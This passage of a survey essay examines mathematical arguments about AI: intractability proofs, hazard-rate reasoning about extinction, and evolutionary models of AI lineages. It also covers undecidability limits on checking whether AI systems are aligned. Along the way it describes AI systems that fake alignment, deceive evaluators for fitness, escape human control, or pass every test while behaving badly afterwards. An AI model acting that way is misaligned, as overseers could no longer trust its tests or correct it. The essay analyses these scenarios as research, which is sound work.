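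### A proof about learning human behaviour

A recent dispute shows how a proof can shift unnoticed from a realistic definition to a much broader one. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim to prove that creating AI with human-like or human-level cognition is intractable. Roughly, a problem is intractable if, for every method of solving it, the time required grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size. For a problem of size n = 100, a method that takes n³ steps needs a million, while one that takes 2^n steps needs about 10^30.

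Their claim is about whether people can make AGI by machine learning, not about alignment. But it resembles the construction version, and it would matter to anyone who hopes to align AI by training it to behave as a good person would. That method cannot work if nobody can train a machine to behave like a person.

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data and can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. She draws examples from a distribution D, each consisting of a situation and something a person might do in it. Situations are strings of n bits. For each situation s, some set of behaviours B_s, out of all possible behaviours B, counts as human-like. Her task, called AI-by-Learning, is to find a program A, no longer than a given limit K, for which

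Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

The left side is the probability that the program's behaviour is human-like, and |B_s|/|B| is the probability that a random choice would be. The margin ε(n) can be very small, as long as it shrinks no faster than one over some fixed power of n. If two of eight behaviours are human-like, a random choice has a 25 per cent chance of being human-like. With n = 100 and a margin of 1/n², the program needs to reach only 25.01 per cent. The learning method doesn't have to find such a program every time, but its probability of success must also be non-negligible.

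This sounds like an easy task. To show that it is intractable, van Rooij and colleagues compare it with another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Here the examples consist of an n-bit string x and a single bit y, and a program tries to predict y from x. The solver can draw as many examples as time allows and knows that one of two things is true:

- Some efficient program, no longer than k, always predicts y correctly.
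- No program of that length is right with a probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−c)), where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

With n = 10,000 and c = 1/2, the second limit exceeds one half by only 1/2^100. The solver has to say which case holds. Telling perfect prediction from guesswork can be hard, because a short program can produce bits that look random to anyone who does not know the program. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that the problem is NP-hard. Roughly, this means that a fast method for it would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

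The proof then proceeds by contradiction. Suppose Dr Ingenia has a fast learning method. We can feed it examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating each x as a situation and each y as the human behaviour. We run the method many times and test the resulting programs on fresh examples. If the best one clearly beats chance, the first case holds; otherwise, the second does. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI-by-Learning is intractable, and they call this the Ingenia Theorem.

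They accept that human cognition may be a form of computation, and so that human-like AI is possible in principle. But they conclude from the theorem that building it within the next few decades is astronomically unlikely, and that any systems built in the short run are "at best decoys". Since they gave Dr Ingenia better conditions than real engineers have, they regard the theorem as a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task. They add that engineers cannot avoid this difficulty by modelling one mental capacity at a time, because putting the pieces together would then be intractable.

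### Guerzhoy's objection

The proof contains a gap, which Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, traces to the distribution D. His objection runs as follows:

1. Dr Ingenia's method has to work on one particular distribution, which pairs situations with human behaviour.
2. The proof gives the method examples from Perfect-vs-Chance. These can come from any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, whether or not it has anything to do with people.
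3. A method that works on human behaviour may fail on those examples, so it need not solve Perfect-vs-Chance.
4. Dr Ingenia could therefore have a fast method without contradicting Hirahara's result.

The gap is easy to miss because D stands for both distributions. Van Rooij and colleagues themselves say that Perfect-vs-Chance has no special connection to human cognition.

Human behaviour has a lot of structure that an arbitrary distribution lacks. People's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and their sentences mostly follow the rules of grammar. But a computer can easily generate "behaviours" that are the scrambled outputs of a cryptographic hash function. A method could learn how people play chess and still be unable to learn to predict those outputs.

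The proof does work if AI-by-Learning requires a method that succeeds on every efficiently sampleable distribution. According to Guerzhoy, the appendix to the original paper describes it this way, as learning "regardless of the distribution". But then the theorem shows only that some easily computed functions are hard to learn, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. Building a machine that behaves like a person does not require a method that can learn everything.

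Guerzhoy also shows that the proof would imply that some learnable tasks are intractable to learn. If we replace human behaviour with the correct labels for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the same mathematics implies that learning to label the photographs is intractable, yet neural networks learned to do so in 2012. A defender could reply that ImageNet is a fixed collection, while intractability concerns what happens as problems grow. That reply doesn't work for Guerzhoy's other example, learning whether an image's average brightness is above or below the midpoint of the scale. The proof would make this intractable too, but it is easy for images of any size.

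The lower-bound claim fails for a similar reason. Perfect data make Dr Ingenia's task easier than a real engineer's, but having to handle arbitrary distributions may make it much harder. Nobody has shown that the idealised task is easier overall.

### Could someone repair the proof?

Guerzhoy describes several barriers to repairing the proof, though he doesn't claim that repair is impossible. A prover would first need to define the distribution of human behaviour mathematically, or at least enough of its structure to show that it is hard to learn, and no one has done this. Restricting D to distributions that a computer can sample efficiently does not help much, because vast numbers of them still resemble no person's behaviour.

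A prover might argue instead that human behaviour contains hard problems because people can follow any algorithm. Van Rooij and colleagues mention that people are generally thought to be Turing-complete, given pen and paper. But people can hold only a few things in mind at once, so they write down the intermediate steps of long calculations. Learning may become easy if the data include those steps, while the task may become unreasonable if they are left out. For example, nobody can learn to predict the messages that a person encrypts with a secret list of random digits, but an AI does not need to do this to be human-like. People may also mostly follow well-known algorithms, whose code a learner could find in its training data.

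Another barrier is inductive bias, the prior expectation of certain patterns that lets a learning method avoid the limits set by the no-free-lunch theorems. Convolutional networks learn well from photographs because their design suits the structure of natural images, and some other design might suit human behaviour equally well. Nobody has proved that people cannot find such a design, though Guerzhoy grants that they may never do so.

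This barrier is harder to overcome than it may look, because Van Rooij and colleagues assume that a suitable program exists. A "learning method" that ignores the data and simply prints that program would be fast and always right, so a fast method exists for the human distribution, even though nobody knows what it is. Intractability means that no fast method exists. It makes sense to prove this about a problem with endlessly many different cases, but not about a single case with a fixed answer. A repaired proof would have to concern what people can find out, which complexity theory does not usually deal with.

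A similar difficulty arises for claims that AI can never do mathematics well. *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) examines the argument that discovering proofs is inherently hard because it is computationally complex, and notes that this complexity applies to a problem with infinitely many instances. A mathematician who wants to prove one theorem faces only one instance, which may be easy.

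### What remains of the argument

As of October 2026, van Rooij and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to Guerzhoy, and later papers have continued to present their theorem as established. *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which published their paper, published his objection in 2026.

Their original paper does answer a different objection, that existing AI systems already seem quite human-like. It argues that this impression comes from weak tests, and that rigorous tests reveal behaviour very different from ours. But the theorem concerns a much lower standard, doing slightly better than chance. A language model that answers a question in grammatical English is already far more human-like than a random string of characters. Van Rooij and colleagues can say that success will collapse as situations become more complex, but the theorem does not specify how complex they have to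 be, so it does not show whether ordinary human life is complex enough.

*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, a later paper by Guerzhoy (2026), adds an argument from human origins. Humans are physical systems, and a physical process on Earth produced them. If no physical process can tractably produce human-level language, then either our existence is an exponentially unlikely accident or the widely believed assumptions behind intractability results are false. Guerzhoy finds it easier to doubt the assumptions. Another possibility is that producing human-level language is tractable but takes an enormous amount of time and resources. Evolution had billions of years and an entire planet, so its success is weak evidence about what engineers can do in a few decades.

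Guerzhoy's refutation removes a reason for thinking that people cannot create AGI by machine learning, without giving any reason to think that they can. He says explicitly that he has not proved that they can, and human behaviour may still turn out to be too hard to learn. He also agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI to be inevitable. That point never depended on their theorem, because anyone who calls AGI inevitable has to show that some feasible method will produce it. Guerzhoy thinks that if anyone ever builds a system with human-level language, they will probably do so before anyone proves it possible.

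## Defining persistence, and models of selection among AI systems

If people build AGI, the convergence version applies to it only while it persists. In *Survival Strategies*, Eubanks (2008) defines survival broadly enough to cover tax records, species and civilisations. Something survives while it remains in a given state, and once it leaves that state it never returns. Someone has to choose the state. A ship whose owners have replaced every plank survives if the state is "sailing under this name", but not if it is "made of these planks".

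For AGI, at least three different things might persist.

| What persists | Which changes it can undergo | Dependence on people | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI system | Repairs and updates, up to a limit that the definition must set | May need people for electricity, parts and repairs | When people shut it down for good or change it past the limit |
| A lineage of modified successors | Any change, if descent is enough; otherwise any change that keeps a named trait | People may decide which successors to build | When the last descendant that counts stops running |
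| A self-sufficient machine economy | Replacement of every part and program | None | When machines can no longer maintain and reproduce machines unaided |

Suppose an AGI designs a better model and then deletes itself. The original system has ended, but its lineage continues. If the better model's only successor is a pocket calculator, the lineage still continues by descent, although it no longer contains an AGI.

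Landry and Ellen's argument concerns only a self-sufficient machine economy. But whichever of the three someone means, the definition should exclude dormant copies. A disk in a vault could preserve an AGI for centuries, and since someone could restart it, the AGI would not have died in Eubanks's sense. If this counts as persisting, the convergence version is false, because an AGI could persist this way without killing anyone.

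### What "eventually" requires

The convergence version also depends on a time horizon. Let h_t be the hazard rate in period t, the chance that a catastrophe happens then if it has not happened before. The probability of surviving the first T periods is

(1 − h_1) × (1 − h_2) × … × (1 − h_T).

If every h_t is below one, the probability of surviving for ever is positive exactly when the sum of all the h_t is finite.

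To see why, suppose first that the sum is finite. From some period onwards, the remaining hazards add up to less than one half. The chance of a catastrophe in at least one of those periods is at most that sum, so the chance of surviving all of them is more than one half. Only finitely many periods come earlier, and each leaves some chance of survival, so the chance of surviving every period is positive.

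If the sum is infinite, the chance of surviving T periods shrinks to zero as T grows. Since 1 − h is never greater than e^(−h), that chance is at most e^(−(h_1 + … + h_T)).

Statisticians use the same condition when they study how long people live. *Is there a cap on longevity?* (2021) notes that if the total hazard stays finite over unlimited time, the probability of never failing is positive. Statisticians sometimes call this probability the "cure fraction".

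| Hazard in period t | Sum of all hazards | Chance of surviving 10,000 periods | Chance of surviving for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 in every period | Infinite | 37% | 0 |
| 0.01 divided by t | Infinite | 91% | 0 |
| 0.01 divided by t² | About 0.016 | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| 0.01 at first, then halving each period | 0.02 | 98.0% | 98.0% |

If each period is one year, a constant hazard of one in 10,000 leaves about a 37 per cent chance of surviving 10,000 years and less than a one in 20,000 chance of surviving 100,000. The second row shows that catastrophe can be certain eventually even if the hazard falls for ever. It may take a very long time, since the chance of surviving a million periods in that row is still about 87 per cent.

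Eubanks gives an example of how risk can fall fast enough. Someone stores data on a hard drive that has a 50 per cent chance of failing each year, adds another drive every year, and replaces any that fail. The data are lost only if all the drives fail in the same year. The chance of this is 1/2 in the first year, 1/4 in the second and 1/8 in the third, so the data have about a 29 per cent chance of lasting for ever. This works only if the drives fail independently. If a comet has any constant yearly chance of destroying them all, the data will eventually be lost, however many copies there are.

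The same mathematics applies to the AGI's own survival. Suppose that in each century an AGI has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone and a 9 per cent chance of breaking down permanently. The hazard to people is constant while the AGI persists, so the convergence version is true of this AGI. But the AGI is nine times as likely to break down first, so the total chance that it causes extinction is only 10 per cent.

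Humanity could also be certain to go extinct without AI, for example if asteroids had the same nonzero chance of wiping it out every year. The statement "if we build AGI, humanity will eventually go extinct" could therefore be true even if AGI were harmless. The convergence version avoids this problem by requiring that AGI cause the extinction, but without a time horizon or a comparison, it doesn't show how much worse off AGI would make us.

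Suppose the annual hazard of extinction is one in a million without AGI and one in ten thousand with it. Extinction is certain in the long run either way, but its probability over a thousand years is about 0.1 per cent without AGI and 9.5 per cent with it. For extinction to be 99 per cent likely within 500 years, the upper limit of Landry's estimate, a constant hazard would have to be about 0.9 per cent a year.

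The comparison could favour building AGI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that once any risky technology exists, halting development still carries risk, and further development can lower the total risk by providing technical solutions sooner or by making people richer and therefore more willing to pay for safety. This doesn't show that AGI would lower the risk, but anyone who rejects AGI because some risk would remain has to compare that risk with the risk of not building it.

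### Selection among AI systems

The hazard from AGI may rise or fall depending on which AI systems spread. In 1863 the writer Samuel Butler suggested that machines would treat people kindly because the machines would depend on them to exist. In 1991 Farmer and Belin argued that artificial life forms that reproduce themselves could evolve beyond human control. Dan Hendrycks argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition among AI developers can favour systems that preserve themselves and acquire resources.

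Two papers from 2026 describe selection among AI systems with equations, so readers can work out which assumptions lead to human extinction.

### Lo and Zhao's model

In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) ask when selection favours AI that benefits people. Their unit is an AI instance, a fixed amount of computing power that runs one copy of a model. Instances that share an inherited policy, such as those of one model family, form a lineage. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which they assume lasts three months to a year.

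In each cycle, an aligned instance spends part of its resources serving people, while a self-directed instance spends everything on making more instances. "Aligned" and "self-directed" describe behaviour, so the model requires no assumptions about what AI systems want. A lineage can contain both kinds of instance, and its aligned share is the fraction of its instances that serve people.

Self-directed instances multiply faster in normal times. But instances of a lineage share code and infrastructure, so a single failure can hit all of them at once. People may then restore some instances, and they may prefer those that have served them. The main quantities are:

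- p, the chance of a shared failure in each cycle.
- c, the fraction of its resources that an aligned instance spends on people.
- s, the accuracy of human targeting. People restore an aligned instance with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s.
- h_H, the number of instances that carry on into the next cycle for each one that people restore.
- h_A, the number that carry on for each instance through the lineage's own efforts.

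Suppose p is 5 per cent, c is 10 per cent, people target perfectly, each instance that people restore continues as a single instance, and the lineage cannot restore itself. A self-directed instance becomes two in a normal cycle.

| Aligned share | Growth in a normal cycle | Growth in a failure | Long-run growth per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | × 2.0 | × 0 | None: the lineage dies at the first failure |
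| 50% | × 1.9 | × 0.5 | × 1.78 |
| 100% | × 1.8 | × 1.0 | × 1.75 |

The half-aligned lineage grows fastest in the long run because growth multiplies from one cycle to the next, so a lineage that falls to zero in any cycle cannot recover. Alignment slows growth slightly in ordinary cycles but protects the lineage against disaster.

In general, if people help only after failures and s is above one half, selection favours an aligned share of

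p/c − (1 − p) × (1 − s + h_A/h_H) / (2s − 1),

or 0 or 1 if the formula gives a number outside that range. In the example it gives 0.05/0.10, or one half. The share can never exceed p/c, so rare failures support little alignment.

If people restore instances without regard to how they behaved, selection favours lineages with no alignment at all. An aligned lineage may make people richer and better able to repair AI systems, but its competitors get the same benefit without giving up anything for it. Contrary to what Butler thought, depending on people is not enough to make AI kind to them unless people also reward the lineages that help them.

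### The two thresholds

Setting the formula to zero gives two thresholds. Selection favours some alignment only if the accuracy of targeting is above

s_min = [(1 − p) × c × (1 + h_A/h_H) + p] / [(1 − p) × c + 2p],

or, equivalently, only if the lineage's ability to restore itself, relative to people's ability to restore it, is below

h_max = (2s − 1) × p / [(1 − p) × c] − (1 − s).

With p at 2 per cent and c at 10 per cent, people have to target with more than about 85.5 per cent accuracy, even if the AI cannot restore itself. Even if they target perfectly, alignment disappears once the AI's capacity reaches about a fifth of theirs.

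Lo and Zhao describe two ways AI could cross the second threshold. First, a lineage might use resources to repair itself. Once a unit of resources protects the lineage more through self-repair than through serving people, selection switches completely from alignment to self-repair. Second, the number of AI instances might grow while total human help stays the same, so each instance gets less help and serving people becomes less worthwhile.

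Human targeting may also decline. People who check how AI systems behave bear a burden, while everyone may benefit from the alignment that results. In the model, if the benefits are completely shared, people who don't check have more descendants, and targeting dies out. This is a weak guide to real societies, which rarely rely on natural selection to determine how many inspectors they have. They can pay inspectors from taxes, and Lo and Zhao acknowledge that institutions could change the result.

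People might also limit how much self-directed AI can replicate. This can work in the model, but if people sometimes misjudge an instance, the penalty must be moderate. In one example with a 10 per cent error rate, selection favours real compliance only when the penalty removes between about 12 and 56 per cent of an instance's offspring. A harsher penalty favours instances that spend resources on looking aligned, because honest ones are still sometimes punished by mistake.

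Alignment also does not necessarily last once people lose this control. Suppose that serving people uses 5 per cent of an instance's resources, people no longer target their help, failures are rare, and 50 AI generations pass in one human generation. A fully aligned lineage then shrinks about thirteen-fold relative to a self-directed one in each human generation.

### When people survive in the model

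Some alignment may still be too little to keep people alive. Lo and Zhao assume that the human population would grow without AI, that aligned activity increases this growth, and that self-directed activity reduces it. Both effects become stronger as the number of AI instances per person rises. If they can become arbitrarily strong, people survive in the long run only if the aligned share exceeds

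d / (b + d),

where b is the benefit of a unit of aligned activity and d is the harm from a unit of self-directed activity.

Suppose b is twice d, so the required share is one third. As before, p is 5 per cent, c is 10 per cent and targeting is perfect, but the AI can now restore itself well enough to outgrow humanity without human help. If its own capacity is 10 per cent of people's, selection favours an aligned share of 40.5 per cent, and both populations grow without limit. If its capacity is 30 per cent of people's, selection still favours some alignment, but the aligned share of 21.5 per cent is below the required third, and the human population shrinks towards zero.

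The results change when AI instances have to share a limited amount of human help. A growing AI population then eventually loses all its alignment. Lo and Zhao prove that the human population then goes to zero with probability one if AI can outgrow people unaided and people need some alignment to survive. They reach the same conclusion when the benefits of targeting are completely shared.

These theorems are the closest the model comes to the convergence version. But they assume that instances must share limited help, which may be wrong. The assumption suits repairs by a technician, who can fix only so many machines in a day, but a single software patch can repair every copy. When Lo and Zhao instead assume that one repair serves every instance and that a larger human population provides more help, people sometimes survive.

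In that version of the model, human growth and alignment strengthen each other, but decline also reinforces itself. Lo and Zhao simulated 1,000 random sequences of failures from the same starting point, with AI that could restore itself. In 52 per cent of them, the aligned share passed the required level within ten human generations, after which people were permanently safe. In one sequence, five failures in the first human generation slowed the AI population enough for people to get ahead. In another, there was only one early failure, and people died out.

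If AI cannot restore itself at all, it cannot drive the human population to zero in this version of the model. As the number of people falls, they repair fewer AI systems, the AI population collapses when systems next fail, and the human population recovers. This result requires AI to depend completely on people for repair, so it does not apply to a machine economy that maintains itself.

### What the model implies for the convergence version

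Lo and Zhao give a counter-model to the inference that selection among AI systems makes human extinction certain. In their coexistence cases, AI systems reproduce, vary, compete and can grow without people, yet people survive. The simulations with random failures also count against the claim that people must die out, because the chance of extinction stays at about half or less instead of approaching certainty.

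Landry and Ellen could reply that AI in these cases still gains something from human help, while fully self-sufficient machinery would gain nothing. In the model, h_A would then be so large compared with h_H that selection favours no alignment, and people die out if self-directed activity can do enough harm. The model therefore supports the convergence version for self-sufficient machinery, but only if we assume something close to the disputed premise that such machinery makes the world unfit for life.

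Even here, the assumption about harm determines whether people survive. The same equations predict extinction if harm is unlimited, but survival if it has a low enough limit, perhaps because people keep land that the machines never enter. For example, if the machines can reduce human population growth by at most 1 percentage point per generation, and the population would otherwise grow by 2 per cent, it keeps growing without any alignment.

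Other assumptions in the model make survival too easy. Both populations can grow forever, so nobody runs out of land, energy or clean water. Ellen's main concern is that machines will change the environment people need, and the model represents all such changes as a single number for harm. The model can refute an argument that infers extinction from selection alone, but not one that adds a detailed and true account of how the environment becomes lethal.

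The insurance effect also depends on instances choosing independently whether to serve people, but copies of one model might well all choose the same action. Lo and Zhao find that selection then favours either full alignment or none, and that the lineage has to depend on people more than in the independent case for selection to favour alignment.

Nobody knows realistic values for the model's quantities. Lo and Zhao assumed that AI could not restore itself and drew 400,000 combinations of values from ranges they chose for illustration. The aligned share reached the required level in only 2.4 per cent of them. When they made four of the ranges more favourable, the figure rose to 99.7 per cent. The result depends heavily on the chosen ranges, and Lo and Zhao warn against reading either number as a probability of survival.

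Selection may also be slow. In three simulated cases with 50 AI generations per human generation, the median time for the aligned share to approach its long-run level after human control ended ranged from 12 to 45 human generations, or roughly 300 to 1,350 years. So even if selection eventually removes alignment, it might not do so within Landry's 500 years.

### Harris's model of self-designing AIs

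In Lo and Zhao's model, lineages differ only in how often they serve people. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) instead considers AI systems that design their own successors, which may share almost nothing with their parents.

Biologists often model evolution as many small, random changes that later changes can reverse. Harris replaces this with an endlessly branching tree of programs. Each program proposes successors with certain probabilities, and evolution never returns to an earlier program. People control each program's fitness, meaning the computing resources they give its descendants.

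Without mutation, mean fitness in a biological population never falls, according to a theorem by the statistician Ronald Fisher. No similar result holds for the tree of programs, because fitness falls in every generation if each program designs a single successor less fit than itself.

A program's own fitness is therefore a poor predictor of its long-run success. Harris measures that success by the lineage exponent, the average factor by which a program's descendants multiply per generation in the long run. If Z(s) is the amount of descendants after s generations, the exponent is the limit of Z(s)^(1/s) as s grows. It equals the geometric mean, over generations, of the descendants' average fitness in each generation.

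For example, let program A have a fitness of 3 and all its descendants a fitness of 1.5. Let program B have a fitness of 1 and all its descendants a fitness of 2.

| Generations | Descendants of A | Descendants of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 6.75 | 4 |
| 5 | 15.2 | 16 |
| 10 | 115 | 512 |

A starts with three times as many descendants, but B overtakes it in the fifth generation. A's lineage exponent is 1.5 and B's is 2, so A's share of the population goes to zero. Harris describes such a lineage as dying out, even though the number of A's descendants keeps growing if resources allow. Anyone who uses his theorems to argue about persistence has to say whether persistence means a lasting share of the population or just some surviving members.

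A descendant can never have a higher lineage exponent than its ancestor, because everything the descendant produces also belongs to the ancestor's lineage. The limit that defines the exponent may not exist if fitness alternates between ever longer good and bad periods. Harris then uses upper and lower exponents, which describe the best and worst long-run growth. A lineage takes over if its lower exponent is above the upper exponent of everything else. If only its upper exponent is above that level, it repeatedly comes close to taking over, but its rivals may keep coming back.

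### Locked copies

To guarantee that fitness rises, Harris adds a condition called η-locking, which requires every program to have at least a fixed probability η (eta), above zero, of producing a locked copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and produces only more locked copies. If fitness also has an upper bound, the population's mean fitness approaches the highest level that reachable programs attain or approach.

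The proof compares growth rates. Locked copies of a very fit program keep multiplying at that program's full rate. Programs that are not locked lose a share η of their offspring to locked lines each generation, so they fall behind. Eventually, locked copies make up nearly the whole population.

A weaker condition, η-preservation, requires each program to have a probability of at least η of producing a successor at least as fit as itself. This sets a lower bound on long-run growth, but mean fitness can keep rising and falling. If fitness has no upper bound, a large part of the population can have very low fitness at times, even under η-locking.

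High fitness among AI systems helps people only if people reward the right things. Harris considers a case in which fitness is the sum of two independent parts, one from real ability and one from deceiving human evaluators. Under η-locking with bounded fitness, selection drives both to their maximum. He suggests basing fitness on objective tests, such as a well-defined computing task. AI systems might still find ways to cheat on those tests, but selection would no longer specifically favour deceiving people.

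### Does Harris's model support convergence?

Harris's model does not include human survival, so Harris proves nothing about extinction. But we can add a chance of catastrophe in each generation that is below one and proportional to dangerous programs' share of the population. Suppose, as before, that these programs are always less fit than the best reachable program by at least some fixed margin. The growth rates in the proof then imply that their share eventually falls at least as fast as a geometric sequence, such as 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on. The chances of catastrophe therefore have a finite sum, so people have a positive chance of surviving forever.

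This is another counter-model to the claim that selection among AI systems makes extinction certain. The AIs persist, design their own successors and compete without end, but the danger they pose falls quickly enough that extinction is not certain. The model does not refute Landry and Ellen's argument about self-sufficient machinery, because people in the model decide which programs get resources. If the machines allocated resources themselves, the theorems would still hold, but selection would favour whatever made the machines spread. Whether that would kill people depends on the machines' effects on the world, which the model leaves out.

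Even with people in charge, the counter-model holds only if they give dangerous programs fewer resources, including programs that behave well until they can do harm. Harris also leaves out communication between AI systems, so in the model they cannot cooperate to escape human control. If total computing power keeps growing, the number of dangerous programs may rise even while their share falls, so a falling share may not be enough if the hazard depends on the number.

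Perfect copying matters just as much. If one locked copy in a million instead changed by accident into a dangerous program, new dangerous programs would keep appearing at a steady rate, the hazard would stop falling, and catastrophe would become certain in the long run, although it might take far longer than 500 years. Surviving forever would again be possible if the error rate kept falling fast enough, for instance because the AIs compared each new copy with a growing number of independent backups.

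## What undecidability results show about checking AI systems

In Harris's model, people can keep resources from dangerous programs only if they can tell which programs are dangerous. Computer scientists have known since the 1930s that no general method can answer certain questions about programs, and several writers have concluded that nobody can verify that an AI is aligned. Their theorems are the best mathematical support for the certification version. The existence and construction versions are different claims that require a further step.

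### The halting problem

Some programs stop, such as one that counts down from ten to zero, and others run forever, such as one that counts up from one. The halting problem is to find a single method that takes the code of any program, along with an input, and always correctly determines whether the program will stop. Running the program isn't enough, because a program still running after a year might stop the next day.

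Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. Suppose there were a program, H, that could do this. We could then write a program D that takes another program's code and uses H to check whether that program stops when given its own code as input. D then does the opposite, running forever if H's result is "stops" and stopping if it is "runs forever". If we give D its own code, H's result is wrong, so H cannot exist. Computer scientists call a problem undecidable if, like this one, no program can solve it correctly in every case.

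### Rice's theorem and a forbidden action

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Rice showed that almost every question about what programs do is also undecidable. His theorem covers any property that is semantic, meaning that it depends only on what a program computes and not on how the code is written, and non-trivial, meaning that some programs have it and some do not. The theorem does not cover "has fewer than 100 lines", which is not semantic, and a checker can decide it by counting the lines.

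"Never takes a forbidden action" meets both conditions. Let the forbidden action be opening the floodgates of a dam, and suppose that a checker could always tell whether a program will never open them. We take any program M and any input w, and write a new program G that does the following:

1. Simulate M on w, without carrying out any of M's actions.
2. If the simulation ends, open the floodgates.

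If M stops on w, G opens the floodgates. If M runs forever, G never gets past the first step, so the floodgates stay shut. We can give G's code to the checker without running it, and the checker's answer tells us whether M stops on w. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do, so no such checker exists.

An undecidability result shows that every checking procedure gives a wrong answer or no answer for at least one program. No single program makes every procedure fail, because for any given program, either the procedure that always answers "safe" or the one that always answers "unsafe" is right, though people may not know which.

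Proofs are a better guide to what people can know. Suppose every safe program had a proof of its safety in some fixed, reliable formal system. We could then check any program by searching through all possible proofs while also running it on more and more inputs for longer and longer. Eventually we would find either a proof that it is safe or an input on which it behaves unsafely. Rice's theorem rules out a method that settles every case, so in any such system some safe programs, though not necessarily all, have no proof of safety.

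Rice's theorem covers all programs, few of which are AGIs, so we need another step to show that no checker is right about every AGI. Suppose we have an AGI that never opens the floodgates. For any program M, we can write a second AGI that answers every request as the first would, but also runs a few more steps of M each time and opens the floodgates if M ever stops. The second AGI is safe exactly when M runs forever, so a checker that was right about every AGI would solve the halting problem, which no program can do. This argument works only if a safe AGI is possible.

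Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues made an early attempt to apply these ideas to advanced AI in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021). They assume that a superintelligence would contain a program able to run every other program, on input that might be as complex as the state of the world. Strict containment would require people to simulate that program, which they call infeasible in theory and in practice. Under this assumption, a question about the superintelligence includes the same question about every program it might run. The argument is weaker if something limits what those programs can do.

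### Gumbau Mezquita's trilemma

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, develops the argument at greater length. He defines an alignment property as the set of computable functions that count as safe behaviour. A system is aligned if the function it computes belongs to that set. The proof works for any non-trivial set, so it doesn't depend on what people want from AI, and it applies equally to the property of printing the digits of pi. He defines an AGI's generality as the ability to compute any computable function, which a home computer with unlimited memory would also have.

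His main result about fixed systems is that no checking method can have all three of these features:

- Soundness: it never approves an unsafe system.
- Completeness: it never rejects a safe one.
- Tractability: its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

In some cases, giving up soundness, completeness or speed makes the other two easy to achieve. A method that rejects everything is sound and fast, and one that approves everything is complete and fast. Neither is useful, but many useful methods also give up one of the three. For example, a building inspector who refuses to approve any design without a full set of calculations gives up completeness, because some of the rejected buildings will be safe.

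Gumbau Mezquita argues that people can't avoid the problem by checking every case, even though real computers have finite memory. The argument relies on a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950. Roughly, no algorithm can decide, for every statement in a standard logical language, whether the statement is true of all finite structures. Gumbau Mezquita treats each structure as a possible arrangement of hardware and surroundings, and concludes that no algorithm can certify safety across all of them.

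He accepts, however, that people can certify any one fixed finite system by exhaustive search, though he adds that the search may take far too long. Chess, his example, has about 10^44 positions. This is a good reason not to rely on exhaustive search, but some proofs don't need it. For example, a programmer can prove that a chess program never makes an illegal move if the program always chooses from a list of legal moves. Similarly, Trakhtenbrot's theorem doesn't stop anyone from proving particular statements about all finite cases, such as that every finite list of numbers has a largest member.

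### What finite tests can establish

Agarwal (2026) had already reached the same trilemma with a different argument in *No Certificate for Alignment*. Part of it combines Rice's theorem with a result about feedforward networks, in which information passes once from input to output. Verifying even simple properties of these networks is NP-hard, so probably no method is fast in every case. Agarwal notes that current language models have limited context and numerical precision, so Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to them, and the obstacle is instead the time that checking takes.

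The other part is that a fast checker can try only finitely many inputs, and two systems can agree on all of those but differ elsewhere. Agarwal illustrates this with systems that receive a number between 0 and 1 and output 1 if it is above a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. A system counts as aligned if it outputs 1 for at least 95 per cent of inputs, so θ must be at most 0.05. A system with θ = 0.04 is aligned and one with θ = 0.06 is not, but their outputs differ only for inputs between 0.04 and 0.06, so a tester who tries no input in that range can't tell them apart.

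The same example shows that the theorem does not cover every checker. Agarwal defines a checker as something that receives the system itself, but the proof assumes that the checker learns only the system's outputs. A checker that can read θ can compare it with 0.05 and always be right. A tester who sees only outputs can also separate the two systems by trying 0.05, since only the first outputs 1. That test gives the right verdict on every system except one whose threshold is exactly 0.05. Agarwal's figure for how many aligned systems a tester must reject assumes that the safety standard is set after the tester has chosen the inputs, so the tester cannot know to try 0.05. Real testers usually know the standard first.

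Agarwal also trained a small network with two inputs and 32 internal units to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square of inputs. A fast and sound method could certify smaller squares covering up to 49 per cent of the area, but not the whole square. This mostly shows the weakness of one method, though Agarwal presents it as confirmation of the trilemma. The 32 units divide the plane along 32 lines into at most 529 regions, and the output varies linearly within each, so an exact check only requires computing the output at the regions' corners within the square.

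Gumbau Mezquita proves several similar results about testing. In one, testers try one more input at each stage, while the system changes so that it behaves well on every input tested so far and badly on all later ones. It therefore passes every test but is never safe. He says that such a system is unlikely to arise by accident, but a system that knew the test schedule could behave this way on purpose.

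These results matter to anyone who can only ask an AI questions, as many outside evaluators do. But a finite proof about a program's code can cover infinitely many inputs. Agarwal gives the example of a proof that a sorting program puts every possible list in order. Gumbau Mezquita overlooks such proofs in arguing more broadly that any checker that finishes must look at a limited part of a system's behaviour, because nobody can inspect infinitely many inputs. Finding such a proof for a large neural network is far harder, and nobody knows how to do it for most of the properties people care about, but the results about testing don't show that it is impossible.

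### Systems that modify themselves

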